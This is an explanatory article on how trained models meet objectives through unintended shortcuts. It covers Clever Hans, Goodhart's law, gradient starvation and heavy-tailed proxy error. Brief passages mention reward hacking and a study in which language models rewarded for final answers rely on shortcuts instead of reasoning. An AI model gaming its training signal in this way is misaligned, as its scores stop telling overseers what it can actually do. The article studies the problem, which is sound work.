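# When a training objective is met by an unintended mechanism: proxy failure in supervised learning and learned reward signals

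## What it means for a training objective to be met by an unintended mechanism

A machine-learning model can score well on the task its designers set without doing what they wanted. The designers usually care about something they cannot measure directly, such as whether a diagnosis rests on signs of the disease. So they train the model to improve a number that stands in for it, called the training signal. This is often the share of examples on which the model's output matches a human label. If the model can score well by a method the designers did not intend, further training may not correct it, and a good score is no longer evidence that the model does what they wanted. The same thing can happen when the score comes from a second trained model instead of from human labels.

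The best-known early case involved a horse.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, was showing visitors a horse named Hans that answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Hans seemed able to add, read, tell the date and name musical notes. Von Osten had taught him with wooden pins and a counting frame, rewarding right answers with bread or carrot. He charged no admission and handed the horse over to investigators, so fraud was unlikely.

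*Clever Hans*, the 1911 English edition of Oskar Pfungst's report on the horse, describes the tests that settled whether Hans needed someone present who knew the answer. Pfungst asked the same kinds of question with a questioner who knew the answer and with nobody present who knew it. When shown numerals on cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 when he did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the results, he got 29 out of 31. Hans also got 4 out of 14 calendar dates right, but his keeper was standing by and happened to know the days.

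Pfungst then fitted Hans with blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and in more than a third of the trials with them, nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around the edge. He was right in 72% of these unclear trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see, which made it look as if the horse did not need to see the questioner.

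Hans needed to see the questioner's posture. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up very slightly, and he stopped. Few of them knew they were doing this. Pfungst checked the explanation by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

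Pfungst did not see the lessons, so he had to reconstruct how the horse picked this up, but his account is convincing. The pins, balls and spoken words kept changing, while von Osten's small movement at the right count stayed the same. A horse that stopped at the movement earned the carrot just as surely as a horse that could count. Hans's mistakes also made him look like a weak pupil, because he was often out by one and did worse with large numbers, but Pfungst traced both habits to lapses in the questioner's attention.

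### Supervised learning, with cows and camels

Supervised learning trains a model on examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the answer a person has attached to it. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, and it turns the photograph into a probability for each possible label. A loss function measures how far off those probabilities are. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, which is about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 0.01 when it is 0.99.

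Training lowers the average loss. For each parameter, the training program computes how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Together, these rates of change form the gradient. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process, often many thousands of times. The designers' idea of the task can affect the result only through the examples, the labels, the loss and the design of the model.

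Designers normally test a model on a random part of their data that they set aside before training. These test data are like the training data (the technical term is "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). Data that differ systematically from the training data are "out of distribution".

Suppose the designers want a model to tell cows from camels, and they collect 1,000 correctly labelled photographs. In 990 of them, cows stand on grass and camels on sand. In the other ten, cows stand on sand and camels on grass. The intended mechanism, which is how the designers meant the model to find the right answers, uses the animal's shape. A shortcut uses the colour of the ground instead.

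| Photograph | Correct label | Answer from the animal's shape | Answer from the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | cow | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | camel | camel | cow |

The last two rows are conflict cases, examples on which the shortcut and the intended mechanism disagree. Researchers often call them bias-conflicting examples. The ground rule gets every conflict case wrong, but it is right on 99% of the training photographs and will be right on about 99% of a random test set with the same mix. If the shape rule misclassifies one photograph in fifty because the animal is far away or half hidden, it scores 98%, and designers who compare the two scores will keep the model that uses the ground rule.

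The general pattern runs in three steps:

1. Two mechanisms fit the training data about equally well, because conflict cases are rare or missing.
2. Training finds the unintended one.
3. From then on the loss is already low, so further training on the same data does little to favour the intended mechanism, and nobody can tell from the score which mechanism produced it.

When several mechanisms fit the training data equally well, the fit does not determine which one training will find, so that needs a separate explanation. It is easy to produce a case where training finds an unintended one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these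 pictures, based on the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched category, so it had been using position. The paper adds that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. Whether training could use the shortcut therefore depended on the model's design as well as the data.

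Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on data like the training data but fails on data that differ. They also point out that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". Someone who wanted to sort photographs by landscape would want the ground rule, and could get it using the same 1,000 pictures and nearly the same labels. Whether a rule is a shortcut or a solution therefore depends on what the designers wanted, which the data do not contain.

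### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and proxy failure

Economists and social scientists ran into a related problem before machine learning researchers did. In July 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, contributed a paper on British monetary management to a conference in Sydney, whose volumes the Reserve Bank of Australia published the next year. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In a recollection reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he says he intended this as a "humorous, throwaway line". But statistical relationships involving money had in fact been breaking down in the early 1970s, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets.

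*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns regularities that are real rather than coincidental but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

The most quoted version of Goodhart's law came two decades after the original and left out the economics. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, drawing on an essay by Keith Hoskin, wrote about audits in British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American psychologist Donald Campbell had independently reached a similar law, in versions dating back to 1969. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. The usual example is school testing, where teachers teach to the test once funding depends on the scores, and the scores become a worse measure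 of what pupils know. Later writers have split Goodhart's law into four variants, and AI researchers call the problem reward hacking when the training signal is a reward.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) argues that all of these describe one phenomenon, which it calls proxy failure. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of a goal. The paper's opening case is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared the plague paid one cent for each rat's tail. Residents brought in thousands. Rats without tails began to appear in the city, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some people farmed rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged.

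On this account, there is pressure towards failure only if something rewards or selects on the basis of the proxy and there are ways of raising the proxy that partly bypass the goal. John and colleagues think that the second condition holds more often in complicated systems, where more causes affect the proxy, though they say this still needs a rigorous test. They do not claim that failure is inevitable, because other forces may counteract the pressure. For example, a peacock whose tail grows too large does not survive to display it.

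Proxy failure can happen without anyone cheating, which is the part of the account most useful for machine learning. The account's cases range from body counts in the Vietnam War to addictive drugs, which raise dopamine, one of the brain's stand-ins for value, without doing the body any good. In its AI cases, selection acts on potential strategies and outcomes. A classifier fits this account without being described as gaming its objective, because training selects among parameter settings by their loss, and some low-loss settings use the ground.

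In one of the critical commentaries, Jakob Kapeller and three co-authors object that a proxy can fail without any feedback, simply because it overlaps only partly with the goal. One of their examples is the public impact of research, which universities estimate by counting things like public appearances and citations in policy documents. These counts were a poor measure even before anyone tried to raise them, because they do not show whether the impact was good. Kapeller and his co-authors note that eugenicists had a huge audience in the 1920s.

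In their reply, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) largely grant the point, but they keep the distinction between "open" proxy failure, where the proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to optimising it, and "closed" proxy failure, where optimising the proxy makes it worse. They do so because the two can call for opposite responses. Optimising harder for an openly failing proxy may still help, whereas doing so with a closed failure will tend to make things worse.

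The cow and camel classifier has elements of both. The collection had too few conflict cases before training began, which is an open failure. But training also makes the score less informative, even though the photographs stay the same. If a farmer who had never seen the collection scored 99% on it, that would be good evidence that the farmer can tell a cow from a camel. The same score from a model is much weaker evidence, because training searched for any parameter settings that would raise the score on pictures like these, and relying on the ground was enough to do that.

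### Overfitting, wrong labels and changed conditions

Several more familiar problems also produce a model that looks good in training and disappoints later.

An overfitted model has in effect memorised its training examples, down to accidents such as a smudge in one photograph. It does badly on fresh photographs from the same collection, so a test on held-out data reveals the problem. A model that identifies cows by the grass under them passes that test easily. More data of the same kind usually reduces overfitting, but it does not remove the shortcut if the cows in the new photographs are still on grass. Geirhos and colleagues say that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

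Wrong labels are a fault in the training signal. If people had marked some camels as cows, a model that recognised the animals perfectly would lose points, and the designers could fix this by correcting the labels. But every label in the example is right. Von Osten likewise rewarded correct totals, so marking the answers more carefully would not have changed what the horse learned.

Conditions can also change in a way that defeats the intended mechanism. A model that recognises cows by their shape will fail in thick fog, because the photograph no longer shows the shape. On a beach, the cow's shape is still clearly visible, but the classifier fails because it relies on the ground, as it already did when it scored 99%.

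In practice, telling these last two apart requires a control. Hans let the men put the blinders on, but he then strained to see the questioner and tore at the lines when anyone tried to tie him, so the inconvenience of wearing the blinders could have caused his failures. Pfungst could rule this out because Hans was nearly always right in the trials where he wore the same blinders but could still see the questioner.

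## Mathematical accounts: why the shortcut is learned and the signal stops informing

Once a model tells cows from camels by the ground they stand on, the training signal can stop being informative in two senses. In the statistical sense, the photographs contain too little evidence, or none, to favour the animal's shape over the ground. This would be a problem for any training method that judges rules by how well they fit the data. In the optimisation sense, the evidence is there, but its gradient has become very small, or the model can lower the loss without learning the shape. How serious this is depends on the loss function, the model and the length of training.

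### Counting the evidence in bits

Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong at random, and that each rule therefore gives a probability of 0.95 to the label it predicts and 0.05 to the other. For a cow on grass, both rules predict "cow", so they give the same probability to whichever label appears, and the photograph is not evidence for one rule over the other. For a cow on sand labelled "cow", the shape rule gives the label a probability of 0.95 and the ground rule gives it 0.05. This is log2(0.95/0.05), or about 4.25 bits, of evidence for the shape rule, where each bit doubles the odds in its favour.

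If nothing else counted, a single conflict case would settle the matter. But training also tends to favour simple rules. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat this as a problem of compression. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the photographs. You could first send a rule and then send whatever is needed to recover the labels from the rule's predictions:

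total cost = bits to describe the rule + the sum of −log2(probability the rule gives to each label)

An ideal learner picks the rule with the lowest total number of bits. Suppose the ground rule takes 50 fewer bits to describe than the shape rule, an invented figure that would be hard to measure for a real network. With 10 correctly labelled conflict cases among 1,000 photographs, the shape rule makes up 42.5 of those bits, so its total is still 7.5 bits higher. With 12, it makes up 51 bits and its total is one bit lower. Each mislabelled conflict case counts 4.25 bits against the shape rule, so at a 5% error rate the average gain per conflict case is 3.8 bits, and the shape rule would typically need about 14 conflict cases to have the lower total.

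More photographs of the same kind therefore help if some of them are conflict cases. If one photograph in a hundred is a conflict case, about 1,400 photographs would be enough. If none are, the ground rule stays exactly 50 bits ahead, however many photographs there are.

Marty and colleagues tested the compression account on handwritten digits with added colours and small watermarks. As the data grew, the networks changed which feature they relied on in the order the theory predicted. More data did not always help. With enough of it, the theory predicts that networks will move from using the digit's shape to a more complicated rule that also uses the watermarks, which are informative in training but may not be elsewhere. The account assumes that networks behave like good compressors, and one modified digit task is fairly narrow support for that assumption.

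Sometimes using the shortcut improves a model's score on the training objective, as when the animal is often half hidden. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for regression, in which relying on the spurious feature can lower the error on data like the training data. It is harder to explain why a model uses the ground even when the shape identifies every animal.

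### How confident answers shrink the gradient

Write y = +1 for a cow and y = −1 for a camel, and let the model output a number f that is positive when it favours "cow". The margin m = y × f is then positive when the model is right, and it grows with the model's confidence. With two classes, the negative-logarithm loss becomes the logistic loss,

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

and its rate of change as the margin grows is

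−1 / (1 + e^m)

Ignoring the sign, this is the factor that scales each photograph's contribution to the gradient. It is 0.5 at margin 0 and 0.0067 at margin 5, 75 times smaller. It is 0.993 for a confident wrong answer at margin −5. The table sums these factors for 1,000 photographs with 10 conflict cases.

| Stage of training | Total from the 990 ordinary photographs | Total from the 10 conflict cases | Conflict cases' share |
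|---|---|---|---|
| Start, every margin 0 | 495 | 5 | 1% |
| Ground rule learned, margins 5 and −5 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 60% |
| Conflict cases fitted too, every margin 5 | 6.6 | 0.07 | 1% |

Once the model has learned the ground rule, the conflict cases hold most of the remaining gradient weight, even though they are a minority. The ordinary photographs also show each animal's shape, and at the start they pushed the model towards using it, but by the second row that push is 75 times weaker. If the collection has no conflict cases, this is the only push towards using shape, and it keeps shrinking as the model grows more confident.

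### Memorising the conflict cases

Although ten photographs carry 60% of the gradient weight, a large network can fit them by memorising their accidental details instead of learning the shape. The last row of the table shows this case, where the loss is low everywhere but the model still uses the ground on new photographs.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied how this depends on model size. An overparameterised model is large enough to fit every training example. They used two image datasets. In CelebA, the model sorts portraits of celebrities into blond and not blond, and blond men are rare. Waterbirds contains water birds and land birds, mostly on matching backgrounds. They gave the rare groups extra weight in the loss so that every group counted equally, and measured worst-group accuracy,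 the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

On CelebA, the smallest network reached a worst-group accuracy of 74%, although it could not fit all of its training data. Networks that did fit all of it fell below 40%, even as their average accuracy improved. On Waterbirds, the best small model reached a worst-group accuracy of 73%, while models that fit all of the training data reached 58% at best. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

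Their explanation is that training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. In the cow and camel collection, suppose again that the shape rule gets one photograph in fifty wrong. A model using shape would have to memorise 20 photographs, and a model using the ground only 10. Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models, where memorising examples increases the squared size of the weights. In a solution that uses the shortcut, that size grows with the number of conflict cases, but in every solution that uses only the intended feature it grows with the whole training set, because that feature is noisy and some fixed fraction of all examples has to be memorised.

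The theorem's conditions are extreme because at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples must follow the shortcut. Under those conditions, a large enough model gets at least two thirds of the examples wrong in the group where it performs worst. In simulations, however, the same effect appeared when nine in ten examples followed the shortcut.

The explanation also predicts that giving conflict cases more weight will not help a model that fits every training example, because in the linear case training reaches the same solution regardless of the weights. Discarding ordinary examples should help, because a model using the intended rule then has fewer of them to memorise. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data reached a worst-group accuracy of 85%.

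*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) isolates the role of memorising more directly by comparing two versions of a small classification problem. In both, the model learns the shortcut first. If nothing in the inputs identifies individual examples, the conflict cases then force the model to switch to the intended feature, and it eventually classifies new conflict cases perfectly. The model never switches to the intended feature when the inputs contain identifying details, because it memorises the conflict cases instead.

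### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally defined the term in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

They approximate the network as a linear function of its parameters. This is accurate for extremely wide networks, whose internal features hardly change during training (the "neural tangent kernel" regime). They then make a table with a row for each training example and a column for each parameter, recording how much a change in that parameter would move the output towards the correct label. A standard decomposition splits the table into separate directions, which they call features. Each feature j has a strength, s_j, and the trained network has a response to it, z_j*, which measures how much the network's outputs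 use that feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz_2* / d(s_1²) < 0

If the first feature were stronger, the trained network would use the second one less. This provably happens under the logistic loss when the first feature is stronger than the second and the sets of examples they cover overlap slightly.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. At first, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate them with a margin of 0.1. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and the usual methods against overfitting all failed to restore the curved boundary. The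 vertical coordinate was about as informative as before, but the network could reach a low loss without it.

The proof covers two classes, two features and a linearised network, and it treats the overlap as small, though the experiments go beyond these conditions. The term "starvation" suggests a gradient that shrinks during one training run, but the definition compares finished networks trained on different data. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show this shrinkage. The fall from 0.5 to 0.0067 shows how it can happen under the logistic loss, but not how much it hinders the learning of any particular feature in a deep network.

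Starvation can be useful when the dominant feature also holds wherever people use the model, because ignoring weaker features then protects against overfitting. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network can get zero loss by learning chess or by learning to read the arrows. They see the harm in the network stopping there, not in its learning the arrows, since the page still contains everything it would need to learn chess. Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs so that learning one feature interferes less with learning another.

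### Why the shortcut comes first

A shrinking gradient does not explain why the model learned the ground before the shape, because the same shrinkage would have kept it from learning the ground if it had learned the shape first. The calculation in bits does not explain the order either, because it assumed a 50-bit advantage for the rule based on the ground. Several mathematical results are attempts to derive the preference for the ground from the training procedure.

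**Large margins.** The logistic loss never reaches zero, so training keeps raising the margins even after the model classifies every example correctly. If a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent gradually approaches the max-margin solution, the weights with the smallest norm that give every example a margin of at least 1.

A preference for small weights favours inputs with large values. Suppose the shape is encoded as +1 or −1 and the ground as +10 or −10. If there are no conflict cases, the smallest weights that give a margin of 1 are 1/101 on the shape and 10/101 on the ground. The ground then supplies 100/101 of the margin because its values are larger.

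Now add one conflict case. The two requirements are

- ordinary photographs: shape weight + 10 × ground weight ≥ 1
- conflict cases: shape weight − 10 × ground weight ≥ 1

Adding them shows that the shape weight must be at least 1, and the smallest solution puts 1 on the shape and 0 on the ground, so a single photograph is enough to eliminate the shortcut. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point this out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A preference for large margins therefore cannot alone explain why the shortcut is learned. Yet when they trained max-margin classifiers on images of digits with an added "background" number, accuracy under a reversed background fell steadily as the correlation between background and label in training got stronger, so something in the digit images must have restored the shortcut.

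*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that irrelevant inputs are enough to make a model rely on a shortcut. Each example had an intended feature of size 1, a shortcut of size 10 and 298 random numbers. The intended feature alone was enough to classify every training and test example correctly, while the shortcut matched the label in 90% of the 1,000 training examples and 10% of the test examples. A linear model got every training example right, but its test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of those where it did not.

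The random numbers make memorising possible. If you square each of one example's 298 random numbers and add the results, you get about 298. If you instead multiply each by the matching number from another example and add the results, the total is typically within about 17 of zero. Weights built from the conflict cases' random numbers therefore raise the margins of those cases a lot and change the margins of other examples much less. Puli and colleagues prove that with few enough conflict cases, enough random inputs and a large enough shortcut, combining the shortcut with memorising needs smaller weights than any solution that relies mainly on the intended feature.

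The model had 300 weights for 1,000 examples, so it was not overparameterised, but it only had to memorise about 100 conflict cases. This qualifies the finding about large models, since a model with fewer parameters than examples may still be able to memorise a small number of conflict cases.

Puli and colleagues chose the factor of 10 to reproduce the observation that models learn shortcuts first. Their theorem explains how a model can favour an easy-to-use feature over one that predicts the label perfectly, but not why the colour of the ground is easier to use than the shape of a cow.

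**Kernel eigenvalues.** Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, look for an answer in how many examples share a feature. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. For a very wide network trained on squared error, the kernel splits the remaining error into separate patterns, and the error in each pattern shrinks in proportion to

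e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate, t is time and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue takes a tenth of the time to learn. For a linear network and data that fall into clusters, Lim and colleagues show that patterns aligned with bigger clusters have bigger eigenvalues. If most photographs follow the shortcut, they make up the biggest clusters, so the network fits them first.

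The imbalance can outlast training. In the simplest case, with cluster centres at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster that holds a share π of the examples ends up with a weight of this size:

π / (v + π)

where v is the average variance within clusters. With v = 1, a cluster holding 49.5% of the examples gets a weight of 0.33, and one holding 0.5% gets 0.005. With v = 0.001 the weights are 1.00 and 0.83. So the size of a cluster matters much less when the examples in it are nearly identical.

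Penalising large margins does not remove this imbalance, so Lim and colleagues conclude that the preference for large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning. This is compatible with the result of Puli and colleagues, who prove that a linear model with fewer inputs than examples uses only the intended feature if it gives every example exactly the same margin. Their proof assumes an intended feature with no noise. When the examples in each cluster vary in every direction, no linear rule can give them all the same margin.

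Cluster size alone does not determine whether a network learns background or shape, because the images in a large cluster of cows on grass share both. The network favors the background if the input values for a cow on sand are closer to those for a camel on sand than to those for a cow on grass. Lim and colleagues show plots of Waterbirds images grouping by background. They also found that, in a standard image network, the shortcut labels matched the leading kernel patterns better than the true labels did, but they had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions.

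LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) learns the shortcut first in a case where the shortcut and the intended feature differ in difficulty but not in size. Every input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ (the "exclusive or" function, XOR). The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share λ of cases. The remaining numbers are noise. The shortcut is easier to learn because it predicts the label by itself, while the first two numbers are useful only together.

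They analyse a network with one hidden layer of neurons, trained on the logistic loss with a fresh batch of examples at every step. Since no example comes round again, memorising plays no part. Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as that neuron's effect on the output.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The weights for XOR can grow at a similar percentage rate, but they also get a small boost at each step that is weaker by a factor of roughly √d, so they fall far behind. By the end of this phase the network's answer is almost always just the third number.
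3. For most of training, the shortcut gives large positive margins on ordinary examples and equally large negative margins on conflict cases. The growth of the XOR weights is now suppressed by a factor that falls exponentially with this margin.

After about as many steps as the network would have needed to learn XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy is close to 100% on ordinary examples and close to 0% on conflict cases. The analysis derives this effect, which gradient starvation also describes, from the training process itself and without linearising the network.

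The third phase of the proof only works if conflict cases become vanishingly rare as d grows. If their share stays fixed, the shortcut eventually stops growing, because the many weak pushes from ordinary examples balance the few strong ones from conflict cases. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model this happens at a margin of

log((1 − λ)/λ)

which is about 4.6 when 1% of examples are conflict cases, close to the margin of 5 used in the table. Both groups still push towards the XOR rule, so the network can learn it later. The simplified model puts its growth rate at 0.40 per unit of training time with 10% conflict cases, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%. (A unit here is one step divided by the learning rate.) Rare conflict cases thus delay the intended rule a great deal without ruling it out. In simulations with enough conflict cases the network did learn XOR, but it kept the shortcut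 too, in a separate set of neurons.

In the model that Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) present in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, computing each step from the whole training set favours the shortcut, while computing it from small random batches favours the intended feature. This seems to conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's result, where the network also trains on batches but the shortcut dominates. The results differ because Li and colleagues assume that the network already contains one part for each feature, whereas in the XOR proof the part for the intended feature barely develops. In Li and colleagues' own experiment with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, which is consistent with their model.

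### Chen and colleagues' screening theorem

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, make a much broader claim, about language models trained with a reward for correct final answers. Their "Shortcut Screening Theorem" involves a causal feature C (the reasoning that leads to the answer), a shortcut S and the reward R. It has two premises:

- On the training data, R is independent of C given S. Once you know the shortcut, the causal feature tells you nothing more about the reward.
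- The shortcut is much easier to learn than the causal feature.

According to the theorem, training "admits" a solution whose internal representation is a function of S and carries no information about C beyond what S carries.

Most of this is already in the premises. The claim that a model using only S can earn as much reward as any other restates the first premise, that S contains everything relevant to the reward. The statement about information holds for any function of S, even in an untrained model. Once you know the ground, an output computed only from the ground cannot tell you anything more about the animal. The remaining claim is that training will find a solution that uses only S rather than one that also uses C. The proof supports this with the second premise and the assertion that training favours what is easier to learn. That assertion is plausible, but a theorem of this kind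 would need to prove it, and LaBonte and Muthukumar needed a long analysis of one small network to do so for XOR.

The first premise is also stronger than it looks. If the causal feature determines the correct answer, the premise can hold only if the shortcut also determines it, which rules out conflict cases. With ten cows and camels on the wrong ground, the animal still affects which answer earns the reward. Chen and colleagues allow for an approximate version in which C adds only a negligible amount of information, but small amounts add up. If all the labels in the collection of 1,000 photographs are correct, knowing the animal as well as the ground adds an average of 0.08 bits of information about each label, or 81 bits in total. That is enough to overcome a 50-bit head start.

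A second theorem puts a lower bound on the error on new kinds of problem, regardless of the amount of training data. Its proof assumes a model whose predictions already depend only on the shortcut, so the amount of data cannot make a difference. More of the same data does not help when there are no conflict cases, but the calculation in bits shows this without the theorem.

Their experiments are more informative. They rewrote 472 mathematics problems with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on final answers scored 79% on the original problems and 44% on the altered ones. The same model trained with feedback on each step scored 81% and 73%. These results are good evidence that models rewarded for final answers can fall back on familiar rules when the instructions change. The experiments do not test whether the reward was independent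 of the reasoning given the shortcut, which is the premise the argument mostly depends on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the other premise, and say that the effect may weaken where the shortcut is hard to learn or the causal mechanism is comparatively simple.

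## Mathematical accounts: what happens when an imperfect proxy is optimised

The mathematics of gradients and margins explains why a model learns a shortcut. Other results, which don't depend on how the learner works, describe what happens to a goal as optimisation raises a proxy that doesn't quite match it. Sometimes the goal keeps improving, and sometimes it ends up worse than it would have been without any optimisation.

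### The four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures, which often occur together.

Regressional failure happens because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal, including luck. Suppose designers train 20 classifiers that are each right 90% of the time, and test each on 100 new photographs. The best score will typically be about 95%, and the winner will score about 90% on its next test. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this is unavoidable with an inexact proxy. The failure is fairly harmless here because the winner is no worse than the others.

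In extremal failure, optimisation leads to a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose a model learns to predict crop yield using data from fields that all received a little fertiliser. In those fields, more fertiliser meant more crop, so a straight line fits the data well. A farmer who uses the model to find the amount with the highest predicted yield will choose the largest amount available, which may kill the crop.

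Causal failure happens when an intervention raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. In the cow and camel example, training can raise the score by making the model respond to grass, which doesn't improve its ability to recognise the animals.

Adversarial failure requires other people with their own aims. If a bank trains a model to predict who will repay a loan, applicants who find out which details raise their predicted chance of repayment can change those details without becoming more likely to repay.

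In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, a shortcut is mostly a causal failure. The closest match is a metric with an extra cause that its designers had not noticed, which an agent responding to an incentive later uses to raise the metric. The match is imperfect because a training program has no aims. This classification also depends on how one describes training. If training only selects from a fixed pool of parameter settings, there is no intervention, and Manheim and Garrabrant would class the extra cause as a source of regressional or extremal failure.

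Shortcuts also produce extremal failures when inputs leave the range of the training data. A search for the picture that the classifier rates most likely to be a cow might end at a bright green field with no cow in it. The classifier fails in a similar way on a cow on a beach, although there the change of location, rather than optimisation, has moved the input out of range.

### A normally distributed error

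The simplest model of regressional failure treats the proxy as the goal plus an error:

proxy = goal + error

Suppose that the goal and the error are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A candidate has a proxy score of 4. The goal and the error play interchangeable parts in the sum, so their expected values must be equal, and they must add up to 4. The expected goal is therefore 2. For normal distributions with other variances,

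expected goal = proxy score × variance of goal / (variance of goal + variance of error)

A proxy score of 4 predicts a goal value of only 2, but that is still better than about 98% of unselected candidates. A score of 10 predicts a goal value of 5, so pushing the proxy higher always helps.

The proxy becomes less useful for choosing among the candidates that remain. Its correlation with the goal is 0.71 over all candidates but only 0.30 among the top 1% of proxy scores, because those scores are close together while the goal values still vary a good deal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal errors this correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly.

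### A heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. One example is an error with the density

(2/π) / (1 + x²)²

This error also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the proxy's correlation with the goal is still 0.71. Someone who checked only the correlation could not tell the two proxies apart. The table shows the expected value of the goal at different proxy scores, with a standard normal goal in both columns.

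| Proxy score | Expected goal with a normal error | Expected goal with a heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |

At a score of 2, the heavy-tailed proxy is the better one because most of its errors are small. Beyond a score of about 3, its higher scores predict lower goal values. A candidate could score 10 with a goal value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a goal value of 0 and an error of 10. With the heavy-tailed error, the second combination is about 18,000 times as likely as the first, so a candidate with a score of 10 almost certainly has an ordinary goal value and a huge error.

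Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both columns, assuming the error is independent of the goal. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the expected goal falls all the way back to its unoptimised average. If the error's tail is as light as the normal distribution's and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal rises without limit.

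The result depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider goals and errors that both follow power laws, a common family of heavy-tailed distributions. If the goal has the heavier tail, its correlation with the proxy among the top candidates approaches 1, because an extreme proxy score usually comes from an extreme goal value. If the error has a much heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative.

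They also offer a rough rule for how selective it is safe to be. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, one should not select a smaller share of candidates than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal, the rule means keeping at least the top 14% of candidates. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from cases where the goal has an upper limit, and it can be far stricter than necessary elsewhere. In one example with two power laws, the rule would have stopped selection at the best candidate in 256, but results on the goal began to worsen only at about the best in four million.

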